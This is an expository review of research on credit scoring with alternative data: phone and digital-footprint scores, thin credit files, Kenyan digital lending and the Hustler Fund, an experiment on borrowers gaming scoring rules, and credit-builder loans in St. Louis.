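| German shoppers with a bureau score | 68.3 | 69.6 |
| German shoppers without one | none | 72.2 |
| South American customers with a bureau file | 51–57 | 61–76 |
| South American customers without one | none | 63–77 |

Combining the two sources raised the AUC to 73.6 percent in Germany but added little in South America, where most bureau files were thin.

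The phone data would have modestly reduced the company's losses. If the company had accepted only the safer half of customers with bureau files, 9.7 percent of those accepted would have defaulted if it ranked them by bureau data, and 8.3 percent if it ranked them by phone data. Among customers with no file, 6.6 percent of those whom the phone data rated as safe as that half defaulted. A lender that relied on the bureau could not have scored these people. This is good evidence that phone records can identify reliable borrowers whom conventional records miss.

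Both studies compare one kind of record with another. Neither tested what a neighbour or loan officer could have predicted, so they don't show that the new scores beat informal knowledge. They also measured behaviour that people had little reason to change. The phone customers made their calls before the company offered them credit, and few shoppers would guess that a capital letter mattered. Berg and colleagues, citing the Lucas critique, expect people to adapt once lenders use such data widely. Buying a better phone to improve a score is expensive, but anyone can learn to use capitals. A later experiment in Kenya measured how far people change their phone use when they know the decision rule.

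### Thin files and "invisible primes"

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, examined how a thin credit file affects mortgage applicants. They linked the credit files of 50 million Americans to property records and household data. A widely used credit score ranked minority and low-income applicants less accurately than others, with an AUC 7 to 9 percent lower. To include applicants whom mortgage lenders had refused, Blattner and Nelson checked whether they later defaulted on other debts, such as car loans.

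Fitting a separate formula to each group, instead of using one for everyone, hardly narrowed the gap, even with machine learning and hundreds of credit file entries. Differences in the files, such as fewer loans and shorter histories, explained about half of the gap, and better algorithms cannot make up for unrecorded payments.

A noisy score hurts good borrowers because a sensible lender gives it less weight. Let $m$ be the average reliability of a group, $s$ an applicant's score, $v$ the variance of true reliability within the group and $n$ the variance of the score's error. When both are normally distributed, the lender's best estimate of the applicant's reliability is

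$$m + \frac{v}{v+n}\,(s-m)$$

Suppose applicants' creditworthiness has a mean $m$ of 50 and a variance $v$ of 100, and two applicants both score 70. If the variance of the error in the first applicant's score, $n$, is also 100, the estimate of that applicant's creditworthiness is 60. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the standard deviation of the error is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants. If the second applicant belongs to a minority, $n$ is therefore 484 and the estimate falls to about 53. A lender with a cutoff of 55 would accept the first applicant and refuse the second.

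In Blattner and Nelson's simulation of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for all groups would roughly halve the gaps in approval rates. They also point out that the disadvantage can perpetuate itself, because someone who cannot get a loan cannot build the repayment record that would add to her credit file.

Alternative data can break this cycle for some people. Di Maggio and two colleagues, one of whom works at Upstart, studied that American online lending platform, which considers education and job history as well as credit records. They compared its decisions with those of a conventional model that Upstart had developed with the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The published version of *Invisible Primes* reports that the platform approved 15 to 30 percent of low-score applicants whom conventional models reject, and offered them lower interest rates. The main beneficiaries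 were "invisible primes", people with thin files and low scores who are nonetheless unlikely to default, who might include recent graduates or immigrants. Most of their gain came from the extra data rather than the more sophisticated algorithm, which fits Blattner and Nelson's finding.

Getting a loan also seems to have improved borrowers' finances. The platform automatically refused anyone with a debt-to-income ratio above 50 percent or a bankruptcy in the past three years, so Di Maggio and colleagues could compare people just either side of those limits. They found that those who could borrow did better afterwards. But people near the limits were heavily indebted or recently bankrupt, so the result may not apply to a graduate whose only problem is a short credit history.

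Other borrowers could be worse off if more lenders adopted such models. In the 2022 draft, the applicants whom only the conventional model would accept tended to be older and have longer credit histories, and they were less likely to have been to college.

### Audits and regulation in 2025 and 2026

In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited 79,251 personal loans that a large American platform made in 2019 without human involvement, to see whether borrowers were charged the right price. If a lender sets interest rates to match risk, loans to different groups should earn roughly the same return. Loans to women earned 9.1 percent a year and loans to men 8.3 percent, so women paid too much for their risk. Black borrowers paid too little, since loans to them earned 7.7 percent, compared with 8.3 to 8.8 percent for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers.

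The platform did not share its risk score, so Coots and colleagues built their own model from the same inputs. Their model overestimated the risk of women and underestimated the risk of Black borrowers. Including sex and race would have corrected the errors, but US fair lending law does not allow it. Blattner and Nelson had found that such information did little to improve how applicants were ranked. The two results are compatible, because a model can rank women correctly among themselves and still rate all of them as slightly too risky. The audit covers a single platform, which had to infer race and sex from names and addresses.

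IFC mapped 448 firms that use alternative data for scoring, more than three quarters of them founded in the past decade. Payment records, such as mobile money and bank statements, are their most common input. Few firms have fully automated the process, but Eshandi, a lender in Zambia, approves very small loans automatically when the applicant's score exceeds 0.9. Women score slightly higher than men in Eshandi's data and more often receive repeat loans. IFC finances lenders and took much of its evidence from the firms themselves. Also, data on approved borrowers cannot show how many good applicants a firm turned away.

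US banking regulators permit alternative data and have issued guidance on its risks, including a joint statement in 2019. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Alternative Data* (2026), which reprints a Federal Reserve Board overview from October 2025, favours financial data, especially the flow of money through a bank account, and singles out small loans as a promising use. It is more cautious about education, employment and digital footprints, the kinds of data that Upstart and the German shop used. A lender can more easily explain to a refused applicant why her bank balance matters than why her email address does. The European Union has gone further and set strict requirements for data protection, fairness and transparency in automated credit scoring.

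### Digital lending in Kenya

Kenya is Africa's leading market for digital lending. The World Bank's 2025 Global Findex report on financial services found that 32 percent of Kenyan adults borrow from mobile-money providers, according to *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026), a study of how firms in Nairobi build credit scores.

Before credit scores, informal knowledge served many Kenyans badly. A 1961 World Bank report discussed why British banks in colonial East Africa preferred to lend to Asian merchants rather than Africans. One reason was that British bankers relied on personal acquaintance to judge who would repay, and they knew very few Africans because they did not socialize with them.

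The phone company Safaricom launched M-Pesa, a service for sending money by phone, in 2007. In 2012, it and a commercial bank launched M-Shwari, which offered loans of roughly $1 to $500 with no collateral. M-Shwari's score drew on calls and airtime purchases, so a customer needed no credit history. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) summarizes research by Bharadwaj and colleagues on M-Shwari's effects. About 34 percent of eligible people took a loan, mostly in addition to other credit. The loans made them about 6 percentage points less likely to go without essentials after losing income.

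Many other lenders followed, including the Silicon Valley apps Tala and Branch. Some charged interest above 100 percent a year and shamed late payers in front of people they knew. Kenya had meanwhile licensed credit bureaus, which quickly filled with reports of missed payments. By 2020 lenders had listed more than 2.6 million people as defaulters. About 15 percent of them, or roughly 390,000 people, had their access to credit reduced over debts of less than two dollars.

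### Building a score in Nairobi

Mwesigwa spent February to November 2025 among Nairobi's startups, banks and regulators. He and his co-authors draw on 32 interviews with 30 people and on observations at four startups, all given pseudonyms. The study mostly describes how lenders work, and much of its evidence is what practitioners remembered or chose to disclose.

The first problem for a new lender in Kenya is getting data. Safaricom has the country's best payment records and does not readily share them. But its payment service, M-Pesa, sends customers a text message after every transaction, so lenders ask borrowers to install an app with permission to read their messages. The app uses these texts to reconstruct the payment history that Safaricom holds. Practitioners call this SMS scraping. A bank manager admitted that the result is not completely accurate.

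Someone then has to work out what the messages mean. A data scientist at one startup, "Moonshot", spent four hours reading transactions to learn how people earned money and whether they saved or gambled. An American startup sent 50,000 messages to a Kenyan contractor to label, with a list of categories such as names, amounts and utilities. The contractor, who knew how Kenyans spend their money, suggested adding food and sports betting.

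These scores therefore depend on informal knowledge, but a different kind from a village elder's. The contractor knows what a bet looks like on a phone statement and how common betting is, but because he doesn't know the borrower, he can't tell that the bet on her statement was for her uncle.

New lenders also have no past loans from which to train a formula, so they often begin with an "expert scorecard", in which experienced credit officers assign points to characteristics they think matter. One data scientist who built early scores for a large bank called this "guesswork, but expert guesswork". The officers base the points on what they have learned from years of meeting borrowers, and the lender uses them at least until it has enough repayment data to replace them.

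Moonshot's first model relied mainly on how much money had passed through an applicant's accounts in the previous six months, and only about 20 percent of borrowers repaid. The team had assumed that someone handling 1.5 million shillings (about $12,000) would certainly repay a loan of 500 shillings (about $4). But such people barely noticed the small penalties for paying late, and many had loans from five or six lenders and chose whom to pay first. Cash flow was a proxy for the ability to repay, but the model had no data on willingness. A loan officer who had dealt with these customers might have judged them better, although the bank experts' scorecards were also guesses.

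Moonshot responded with surveys and focus groups on how borrowers think about debt. It also began adjusting the size of loans instead of only approving or refusing them. Two applicants might both seem able to repay 20,000 shillings, but the one whose past behaviour raises doubts starts with a smaller limit, which rises if she repays. This lets a lender make a small loan to someone it might otherwise refuse. But it also gives borrowers who plan to default a reason to repay small loans until they qualify for a large one.

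Even established lenders predict new customers' behaviour poorly. They usually report the Gini coefficient, which is twice the AUC minus one. A data scientist at a large bank considered 0.3 decent for new applicants and 0.6 good for existing customers, equivalent to AUCs of 65 and 80 percent. A manager at another bank complained that scorecards with a Gini above 0.8 still produced defaults of 15 percent or more. Mwesigwa and colleagues think that such a high Gini should mean defaults of 3 to 6 percent, but a Gini, like an AUC, measures only how well a scorecard ranks borrowers by risk, and doesn't determine the default rate. If 15 percent of applicants were bad risks, a lender that ranked them perfectly but lent to everyone would still see 15 percent of its loans default.

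The same manager said that 20 to 30 percent of new mass-market customers fail to repay. Lenders accept these losses because customers who repay come back, and their later loans cover the cost. Lenders therefore make first loans partly to find out who is reliable.

### When ordinary behaviour looks suspicious

Lenders have good reason to worry about manipulation, because some borrowers change SIM cards to escape their debts and others try to push up their credit limits. Moonshot assigns each phone an identifier and looks for signs of fraud, such as one phone used for 20 applications in ten days under four phone numbers.

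A fraudster might do this, but sharing a phone is also common in rural Kenya and among poor people in the cities, the customers digital lenders say they want to include. A woman who applies on her sister's phone may be treated as suspicious because of how her sister and neighbours used it. Her neighbours could easily explain the arrangement, but the model has no input for their explanation. The example of 20 applications is extreme, and Mwesigwa and colleagues do not measure how many honest borrowers such checks exclude.

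Phone numbers cause a similar problem. Phone companies resell numbers that have been inactive for some time, and an engineering manager at a large phone company described numbers that had belonged to six or seven people in turn. Lenders often use the number to identify the borrower, so if a previous owner defaulted, the new owner can have the bad debt on her record and even be listed with a credit bureau. She may only find out when a lender refuses her.

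One bank found that customers could raise their loan limits by moving more money through their accounts, so it restricted how much this activity counts. Its final score gives 85 percent of the weight to credit bureau data and 15 percent to an internal score based on the bank's own data. If a customer raises her internal score by 40 points through pointless transfers, her final score rises by only 6. The bank also caps how far loan limits can grow and checks what the customer can afford.

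The bank gives account activity little weight because people could fake it. This protects the bank but disadvantages people with little or no credit bureau history, who have mainly their account activity to show. The Federal Reserve's preference for cash-flow data faces the same difficulty, since money moving through an account is useful evidence only as long as few people move it just to look creditworthy.

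Borrowers with bad credit bureau records still get loans from savings cooperatives by appealing to directors and loan officers they know, often through a church. The engineering manager blamed these personal ties for many of the country's bad loans. A director may know that such a borrower is reliable or may be doing a friend a favour, and the study has no repayment data to distinguish the two.

### The Hustler Fund

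In November 2022 President William Ruto's government launched the Hustler Fund, a digital lending scheme for people existing lenders neglected. New borrowers could get 500 shillings for 14 days. According to the engineering manager, existing scores excluded most of the population, so the designers left out two of the usual inputs, sports betting and account turnover. Ruto also announced that the Fund would not report defaulters to the credit bureaus.

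Repayment was poor. The Kenya Human Rights Commission's *Failing the Hustlers* (2025) gives a default rate of 68.3 percent and calls for the government to scrap the Fund. Kajilwa's *Why civil society wants Hustler Fund scrapped* (2025) dates that figure to December 2023. But Citizen Digital's *KHRC wants 'failed' Hustler Fund scrapped, warns of attempts to reform it* also cites a 2023 report by Kenya's Auditor General that put the rate at 32 percent. The Auditor General's office could not give an opinion on the Fund's accounts because documents were missing, so neither figure is certain.

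A default rate can also measure either the share of borrowers who default or the share of money lost. Suppose one borrower takes and repays 20 loans of 500 shillings, while two others each take one and never repay. Two thirds of the borrowers have defaulted, but the lender has lost only 1,000 of the 11,000 shillings it lent, or 9 percent. The difference matters more as repeat borrowing grows. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports strong repeat borrowing from the Fund, which by the government's count had lent 90 billion shillings to 28 million borrowers by July 2026. A year earlier, a senior official said that about 5 million of its then 26 million borrowers were repaying really well.

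The Fund ignored predictive data, but that may not be why it failed. It also lent to people whom others had refused and removed a major penalty for not repaying, and many borrowers may have seen the money as a political gift. Any of these could have raised defaults, and the published figures cannot separate their effects.

The Fund does give people a chance to build a record. President Ruto said in mid-2026 that it had helped about 2 million people leave the credit bureau blacklist and that nearly a million qualified for loans of up to 150,000 shillings, as Kamau reports in *Ruto* (2026). If those numbers are right, loans too small to start a business have still helped many people qualify for loans large enough to do so. Some American lenders also sell loans whose main purpose is to create a credit record.

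### Inclusion and its price

There is strong evidence that alternative data bring people into the credit market. Phone records identified reliable customers in South America who had no credit file, and M-Shwari reached Kenyans whom banks had ignored for decades. An unpublished report for the World Bank and IFC, which Mwesigwa and colleagues cite, estimates that such data could raise the share of small Kenyan businesses with usable credit records from 40 to 75 percent. There is less evidence on whether borrowers end up better off, especially at interest rates above 100 percent.

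Mwesigwa and colleagues argue that lenders also reshape borrowers' lives to suit the models. Officials urge people to treat their behaviour as an asset, and a habit such as sharing a phone counts against them. The interviews clearly show that lenders design their systems this way, but they are weaker evidence that many borrowers have changed their habits, because most interviewees worked for lenders or in technology and policy. There is also little sign that these lenders gave up informal knowledge, since most had never met their customers.

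Kenyan law partly protects borrowers. The Data Protection Act of 2019 created a regulator to hear complaints, but the rules on sharing credit information do not make clear whether lenders may use alternative data. A borrower may consent to an app reading her messages, but it is hard for her to refuse when she needs money for school fees.

People who fail the first test are probably harmed most. Suppose a lender accepts 1,000 people with no credit history and a quarter of them do not repay, in line with the bank manager's estimate. The other 750 gain a record that may help them borrow more. If the lender reports the 250 defaulters, they have a record that is worse than none, and some may have missed a payment because of a bad week or a recycled phone number. Lenders say they need the threat of listing to make people repay, and the Hustler Fund's losses are at least consistent with that. But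 the 390,000 Kenyans listed in 2020 over debts of less than two dollars owed under $780,000 in total.

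## An experiment in Kenya on changing behaviour to suit an algorithm

Nairobi's lenders worry about borrowers who manipulate their scores, but interviewing them cannot measure how much ordinary people change their phone use to suit an algorithm. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight measured this in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025). In 2019 and January 2020, they paid smartphone owners in Nairobi according to randomly assigned rules about phone use and recorded how people responded. They used the results to design a rule that accounts for manipulation in advance, then tested it against a standard one. An early draft was titled *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), and the final version appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2026, according to EconPapers.

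About 27 percent of Kenyan adults had a digital loan outstanding around that time. In 2015 Bloomberg reported on a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for months, worked out the rule and took $30,000 in a day. Honest customers also change their behaviour. In a 2018 survey in Kenya and Tanzania, respondents' top five reasons for saving in a mobile-money account included the hope of a larger digital loan.

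### How people respond to a score

Suppose a lender observes one behaviour, such as the number of calls someone makes in a week, and sets the size of her loan by a linear rule:

$$\text{decision} = \alpha + \beta x$$

Here $x$ is the behaviour, $\beta$ is the number of points each unit earns, and $\alpha$ is a constant that is the same for everyone. Each person has a natural level of $x$, the level she would choose if nobody were scoring her. Moving away from it takes time or money, or annoys her. In the model, the burden of a shift of $s$ units is $\tfrac{1}{2}cs^2$, so doubling the shift quadruples the burden. $c$ is high if she finds the behaviour hard to change.

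Each extra unit earns her $\beta$ points and costs her about $cs$, so she stops when the two are equal, at a shift of $\beta/c$. With several behaviours, $\beta$ becomes a list of weights and $c$ becomes a table of costs, $C$. The behaviour the lender sees, $x^*$, is then

$$x^* = x + C^{-1}\beta$$

where $x$ is now her natural behaviour. The table $C$ also allows for links between behaviours. In the experiment, for example, people whom the researchers paid for missed incoming calls sent more texts, perhaps asking friends to ring them.

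Suppose $\beta$ is 2. A person with a $c$ of 0.5 shifts by 4 units, gains 8 points and has a cost of 4. A person with a $c$ of 2 shifts by 1 unit, gains 2 points and has a cost of 1.

If everyone had a $c$ of 0.5, everyone would gain 8 points, and the lender could subtract 8 from $\alpha$ and make the same decisions as before. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) confirm this with a simulation in the appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, in which equal shifts waste people's effort but don't make the predictions less accurate. Predictions get worse when people differ in their ability to manipulate. The two people above gain 5 points on average. After the lender subtracts 5, it overrates one by 3 points and underrates the other by 3, although neither has become more or less likely to repay.

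Differences in how easily borrowers can change their behaviour can also help the lender. If reliable borrowers find a behaviour easier to change, the amount someone changes it is a sign of reliability, and the lender should give the behaviour more weight. The discussion below assumes that how easily borrowers can change a behaviour is unrelated to their reliability.

### Choosing a rule that allows for manipulation

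Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. In 2016, Moritz Hardt and co-authors modelled it as a game in which a decision-maker announces a rule and people respond at a cost to themselves. They showed that finding a near-optimal rule is computationally intractable in general, but gave an efficient method for certain kinds of cost. The class they studied includes linear rules with quadratic costs.

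An example with invented numbers shows what a good rule looks like. Suppose $c$ is 0.5 for half the population and 2 for the other half. Natural behaviour has a variance of 4 across people, and the ideal decision rises by exactly 2 points per unit of natural behaviour. The table gives the average squared error of the lender's decisions for different weights, after the lender has adjusted $\alpha$ to remove the average shift.

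| Weight $\beta$ | Error if nobody responds | Error after people respond |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 9.00 |
| 1.6 | 0.64 | 4.33 |
| 1.51 | 0.95 | 3.90 |
| 1.33 | 1.78 | 3.56 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.56 |
| 0 | 16.00 | 16.00 |

A standard method fitted to data from before anyone knew the rule gives a weight of 2 and appears perfect. Lowering the weight discards some real information, but it also gives people less reason to manipulate, and each unit of manipulation earns them fewer points. The gap in points between the two types is $1.5\beta^2$, where $\beta$ is the weight, so halving the weight cuts the gap to a quarter. The best compromise is a weight of 1.33.

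The "strategy-robust" estimator of Björkegren and colleagues finds this compromise for many behaviours at once. It chooses the rule that minimizes

$$E\left[\left(y-\alpha-\beta'(x+C^{-1}\beta)\right)^2\right]$$

where $y$ is the decision the lender would make if it knew the truth about the person. An ordinary regression has the same form but uses $x$, people's behaviour before the rule existed. The robust version uses the behaviour that the response formula predicts for each candidate rule.

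LASSO, the standard method in the experiment, also reduces weights by penalizing their total size, so behaviours that contribute little to the prediction drop out. With only one behaviour, LASSO might happen to produce a weight near 1.33, but with several it can drop the wrong ones, because it selects behaviours by how well they predicted the outcome before anyone had a reason to fake them. In one simulation, the stronger of two predictors was eight times as easy to change as the weaker. LASSO dropped the weaker one first, whereas the robust method moved weight towards it.

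A lender could instead exclude every behaviour that is easy to fake. Björkegren and colleagues tried this in simulations and found that it sometimes made decisions worse, because some of those behaviours still carried useful information. Reducing their weight, as the Kenyan bank did with account activity, keeps some of that information.

### Why retraining may not be enough

Many firms deal with manipulation by keeping the rule secret and periodically refitting it on new data. In the example, a lender that starts with a weight of 2 and refits after people respond will choose 1.28. People then manipulate less and the data become more reliable, so the next refit gives 1.63. After several more rounds the weight settles at about 1.51, where the error is 3.90, compared with 3.56 for the robust rule.

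Juan Perdomo and co-authors named this wider problem *performative prediction* in 2020, meaning prediction that changes the outcome being predicted. They showed that repeated retraining settles on a stable rule under certain conditions, broadly when people's behaviour does not respond too strongly to the rule. But a stable rule is only the best one for the data it produces, and another rule might perform better on the data that it would produce.

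Retraining sometimes never produces a stable rule. Björkegren and colleagues simulated three behaviours and a population in which half the people found manipulation ten times as hard as the other half did. The refitted rule alternated between a weight of about 3 on the most easily faked behaviour and a weight near zero. Each version looked accurate on the latest data but failed when people responded to it, with squared errors of about 4,200 and 1,490 in the early rounds. The robust rule's error was 6.9. The researchers chose the simulation's numbers to show a case in which manipulation does a lot of harm, so the results don't indicate how much harm it usually does.

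The robust rule works only if the lender sticks to it. At a weight of 1.33 people manipulate less, and a regression on the resulting data would give a weight of 1.6. If the lender adopted that weight, its error would rise to 4.33 once people had adapted. Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information* contrasts decision-makers who can commit to a rule, such as Google ranking web pages or a government targeting aid, with competitive markets such as lending. In a market, lenders settle on whatever makes the best use of the current data, so a lender that deliberately ignored part of a valid signal could lose good borrowers to a rival. The paper mentions that government policy or collusion might make the market's decisions more accurate. Kenya has many competing digital lenders, so even a lender that knew the best weight might find it hard to keep using it.

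### Measuring what people can change

The experiment used an app called Smart Sensing, which Björkegren and colleagues built with the Busara Center, a research organization in Nairobi. The 1,557 participants were adults who owned smartphones. The app ran in the background, as a digital lender's would, and recorded more than 1,000 indicators, including calls, texts, battery level and use of other apps. Each Wednesday participants could open a new "challenge", and the researchers paid them by mobile money a week later.

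In control weeks, participants did not have to do anything differently. In other weeks, the app offered a reward for one behaviour, for example 12 shillings for each incoming call, up to 250 shillings (about $2.50). A few participants lost money for each action instead. The researchers randomly assigned both the behaviour and the rate, so they could compare weeks to measure how much people changed their behaviour for a given reward.

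Together, the rewards clearly changed people's behaviour, but the estimates for individual behaviours are often imprecise. For example, each cent offered per text led people to send about 25 more texts that week, with a standard error of 16. Björkegren and colleagues combined the data from all the challenges to estimate the cost $c$ of each behaviour. The last column of the table below applies the response formula to a reward of one cent per action.

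| Behaviour | Estimated cost $c$ | Predicted extra actions per week |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Texts are cheap to send, and friends usually text back. Calls cost more, and incoming calls depend on someone else. People found averages and measures of variation much harder to change than simple counts. Average battery level, which Farrell and Fourcade mention as a signal in credit scoring, was among the study's better predictors but also easy to manipulate.

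People who described their technical skills as advanced found it about 9 percent easier to change their behaviour. This is a small part of the variation, since someone at the 90th percentile of ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. Most of the variation was unrelated to anything the researchers had measured, so a lender could not correct for it just by asking applicants how good they are with phones.

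Few lenders will run a long experiment before launching a score, so Björkegren and colleagues also asked 171 people, mostly American online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to each reward. The guesses correlated only loosely (0.30) with the measured costs. In simulations, a rule based on the guesses still achieved most of the robust method's gain in predicting income, but it made almost no difference in predicting scores on a reasoning test. This suggests that informal knowledge of what is easy to fake could improve a score. The survey did not include loan officers, who might have guessed better.

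### The cost of disclosing the rule

Because financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, in the final stage they instead offered participants up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. Other challenges rewarded people for appearing to be intelligent, married or good with technology. Each classification rule used at most three behaviours. The researchers randomly varied whether LASSO or the robust method had produced the rule, and whether participants could see it. Those who could see it were given the rule in plain words, with sliders that showed what they would earn for any number of calls or texts.

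For income, LASSO's rule paid 0.63 cents for each call made and 0.07 cents for each text received, and deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent. The robust rule paid 0.54 cents per call but deducted only 0.11 cents per text sent, and it did not count texts received. It also deducted 0.12 cents for each evening text, because evening texts were somewhat harder to manipulate.

People who could not see the rule were poor at guessing it. Across all the challenges, only 39 percent of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75 percent when people could see it. Most of the changes were too small or too noisy to be statistically significant. Secrecy therefore seems to have worked over a single week, but that doesn't mean it would last against someone with more time, such as the fraudster with the 30 SIM cards, who had several months.

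The researchers measured accuracy by the typical dollar gap between what the app paid someone and what it should have paid, given that person's actual income, intelligence or other characteristic.

| Rule | Typical error when secret | Typical error when disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (LASSO) | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23 percent, with a standard error of 5.9 percentage points. A lender that switched to the robust method when it disclosed its rule would see an error 9.3 percent higher than that of the secret standard rule, with a standard error of 4.2 points. That increase is 59 percent smaller than the one from disclosing the standard rule, though the 59 percent figure has a wide standard error of 18.7 points. Compared with the robust rule's own error when secret, the increase is about 11 percent.

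These figures indicate how much accuracy is lost by giving people a right to see how decisions are made, as some governments already do. European data protection law, for instance, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. Many regulators would probably accept an error about a tenth larger, especially since borrowers who can see a rule can also point out mistakes in it. But the experiment tested an unusually clear form of disclosure. A bank that publishes a formula with hundreds of inputs would explain less to honest borrowers, and might still reveal enough for a determined fraudster to manipulate it.

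The estimates have several weaknesses. Björkegren and colleagues chose outcomes partly because the two methods gave different rules for them, which may overstate the robust method's usual benefit. In the income challenge alone, the robust rule did only slightly better when disclosed, and the difference was not statistically significant. They also reran the comparison without people they had previously paid to change a behaviour in the rule. This removed about a seventh of the observations for secret rules, yet the standard rule's error was higher when secret ($5.12) than when disclosed ($4.68). The estimate for the secret rule is very noisy in this sample, but the result makes the 23 percent figure look fragile. The robust rule still had the lower error in both conditions.

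The response model was also only partly accurate. It predicted the error of the disclosed robust rules well, at $4.02, but predicted $7.78 for the standard rules, when the actual error was $4.64. It was better at ranking the rules, but without the unexplained differences in people's ability to manipulate, it ranked the disclosed rules no better than a model in which nobody responds. The researchers set the assumed size of these differences partly by judgement.

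Phone use was a weak guide to the participants' characteristics even without manipulation, explaining only about 3 percent of the variation in income or in reasoning scores. Using it to predict either one reduces the typical error by about 1.5 percent compared with guessing the average for everyone. A small amount of manipulation could therefore make a disclosed score less accurate than guessing the average.

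Real loans could produce more or less manipulation than the experiment did. The average weekly payment under the disclosed rules was under $4, close to a typical first digital loan in Kenya at the time. Borrowers who repay can qualify for much larger loans and have months to learn what works, which could increase manipulation, but having to repay the money could reduce it. The experiment tested only linear rules, so it is also uncertain how people would respond to the more complicated models that some lenders use.

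### Manipulation and improvement

The experiment was designed so that any change in behaviour in the final stage was manipulation. The app estimated fixed facts about people, and making more calls for a week does not raise anyone's income. Lenders find it harder to tell manipulation from improvement. Someone who saves in a mobile-money account to qualify for a larger loan may be trying to make her record look better, but the savings could also cover a payment in a bad month.

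In the earlier example, the person with a $c$ of 0.5 shifted by 4 units and gained 8 points. If each unit also made her 2 points more reliable, she would deserve all 8. A lender that mistook this improvement for manipulation and cut the weight from 2 to 1.33 would discourage her from becoming a better borrower, because she would then shift by only 2.7 units.

In 2019 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied how to reward the right kind of effort. In their model people divide effort among activities, some of which improve the target while others improve only the measurement, as when a student can either study or cheat. They proved that if any reasonable rule can lead people to choose the desired activities, a linear rule can too. The designer still has to know what each activity does. John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt argued in 2020 that designing such rules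 is therefore a problem of cause and effect. Past loans may show that savers repay more often, but this could be because saving helps people repay or because careful people do both. The manipulation costs that Björkegren and colleagues measured cannot settle the question either, because they measure only how hard a behaviour is to change.

Even when a lender is right to suspect manipulation, honest applicants may bear much of the cost of stopping it. Milli and co-authors analysed this social cost in 2019. Suppose that reliable applicants naturally score 10 on some behaviour and unreliable ones score 7, that a loan is worth 5 to anyone, and that the lender accepts everyone who reaches 10. An unreliable applicant with a $c$ of 0.5 can reach 10 at a cost of 2.25, so he gets a loan. If the lender then raises the cutoff to 13, reaching it would cost this applicant 9, so he gives up. But reliable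 applicants with a $c$ of 0.5 now have to spend 2.25 to get a loan they used to get without effort. Reliable applicants with a $c$ of 2 would have to spend 9, so they go without.

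## Credit-builder loans and recorded lending circles

The phone owners in Nairobi changed habits that a lender might measure. In the United States, people with little credit history or a poor score can deliberately add good entries to their credit record. Credit unions sell them loans designed for this. A nonprofit in San Francisco reports payments that members of savings groups make to one another, and several companies now report rent. Lenders benefit from the new entries only if the people who add them are more likely to repay.

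### How a credit-builder loan works

A credit-builder loan reverses the usual order of lending, because the borrower pays before she receives the money. St. Louis Community Credit Union starts by placing $600 in a locked savings account. The borrower makes 12 monthly payments of about $54, and the credit union releases $50 to her ordinary account immediately after each one. Over the year she pays $648 and gets $600 back, and the difference covers staff time.

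Because the credit union risks no money, it doesn't check applicants' credit reports. It reports the loan to the three national credit bureaus as an ordinary instalment loan, one with fixed regular payments, and it reports late payments as well as timely ones. If a payment is 30 days late, the credit union uses the locked money to close the loan, but the late payment stays on the borrower's credit report for seven years.

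A borrower who leaves her money in the account has in effect paid $48 for help with saving $600. If she withdraws each $50 immediately, she pays $4 a month to show that she can pay on time, and she is without the full $54 for only a few minutes. About 40 percent of the borrowers in a trial at the credit union were more than 30 days late at least once, even though this ought to be an easy test.

### The trial in St. Louis

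Burke, Jamison and colleagues (2022), in *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?*, tested whether the loan raises credit scores. Between October 2014 and February 2015 they recruited 1,531 members of the credit union who said they were interested in the loan. Their average FICO score was about 560, compared with a national average of about 700, and nearly a fifth had no score. Most had less than $54 in their credit union accounts.

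Every member could take out a loan, but the researchers randomly chose about half of them and told them that they would first have to complete 50 minutes of online financial education. Staff often waived the requirement and only six people started the course, but the prospect of it put many people off. Within 18 months, 12 percent of this group had taken a loan, compared with 30 percent of the group that could sign up on the spot. The two groups were otherwise alike, so any later difference in their credit scores should come from the extra loans.

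The easier offer made hardly any difference to credit scores. Among members who already had a score, its average effect was −1.9 points, with a standard error of 2.7. It also had no clear effect on whether people had a score. In both groups, nearly half of those who began without one had one 18 months later.

This average seems to combine opposite effects. Burke and colleagues used machine learning to look for characteristics associated with larger or smaller effects, and members' instalment borrowing before the trial stood out. After six months, the easier offer had raised scores by an estimated 15 points in the third of members with the least instalment borrowing and lowered them by an estimated 17 points in the third with the most. Both figures include the many people who declined the loan. Burke and colleagues estimated that members of the low-debt third who took the loan gained roughly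 70 to 80 points, enough to get a noticeably cheaper car loan. The pattern was similar after a year, but there was no sign of it at 18 months, so the gains and losses may have been temporary.

Missed payments probably explain much of the harm. Members in the high-debt third fell behind more often when they had the easier offer, mostly on loans other than the credit-builder loan. It is still puzzling that a $54 payment, nearly all of it returned at once, would make members fall behind. Burke and colleagues suspect that people overestimate how easily they will keep up with their payments. They tried to interview participants about this, but too few responded.

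The study recommends that lenders screen out people who already have instalment debt, or first help them to manage it. A credit report would show this debt, but the credit union doesn't check one. In this case, the credit union could have protected some of its borrowers by using more recorded information.

### Why borrowers' scores rose anyway

People who took the loan went on to have scores about 11 points higher than people who didn't, after adjusting for their starting scores. Burke and colleagues attribute the difference to selection. They argue that people tend to sign up when their finances are already improving, perhaps because they have found steadier work or decided to clear their debts, and that their scores would have risen without the loan. A company that sells credit-builder loans could still easily present the difference as proof that its product works.

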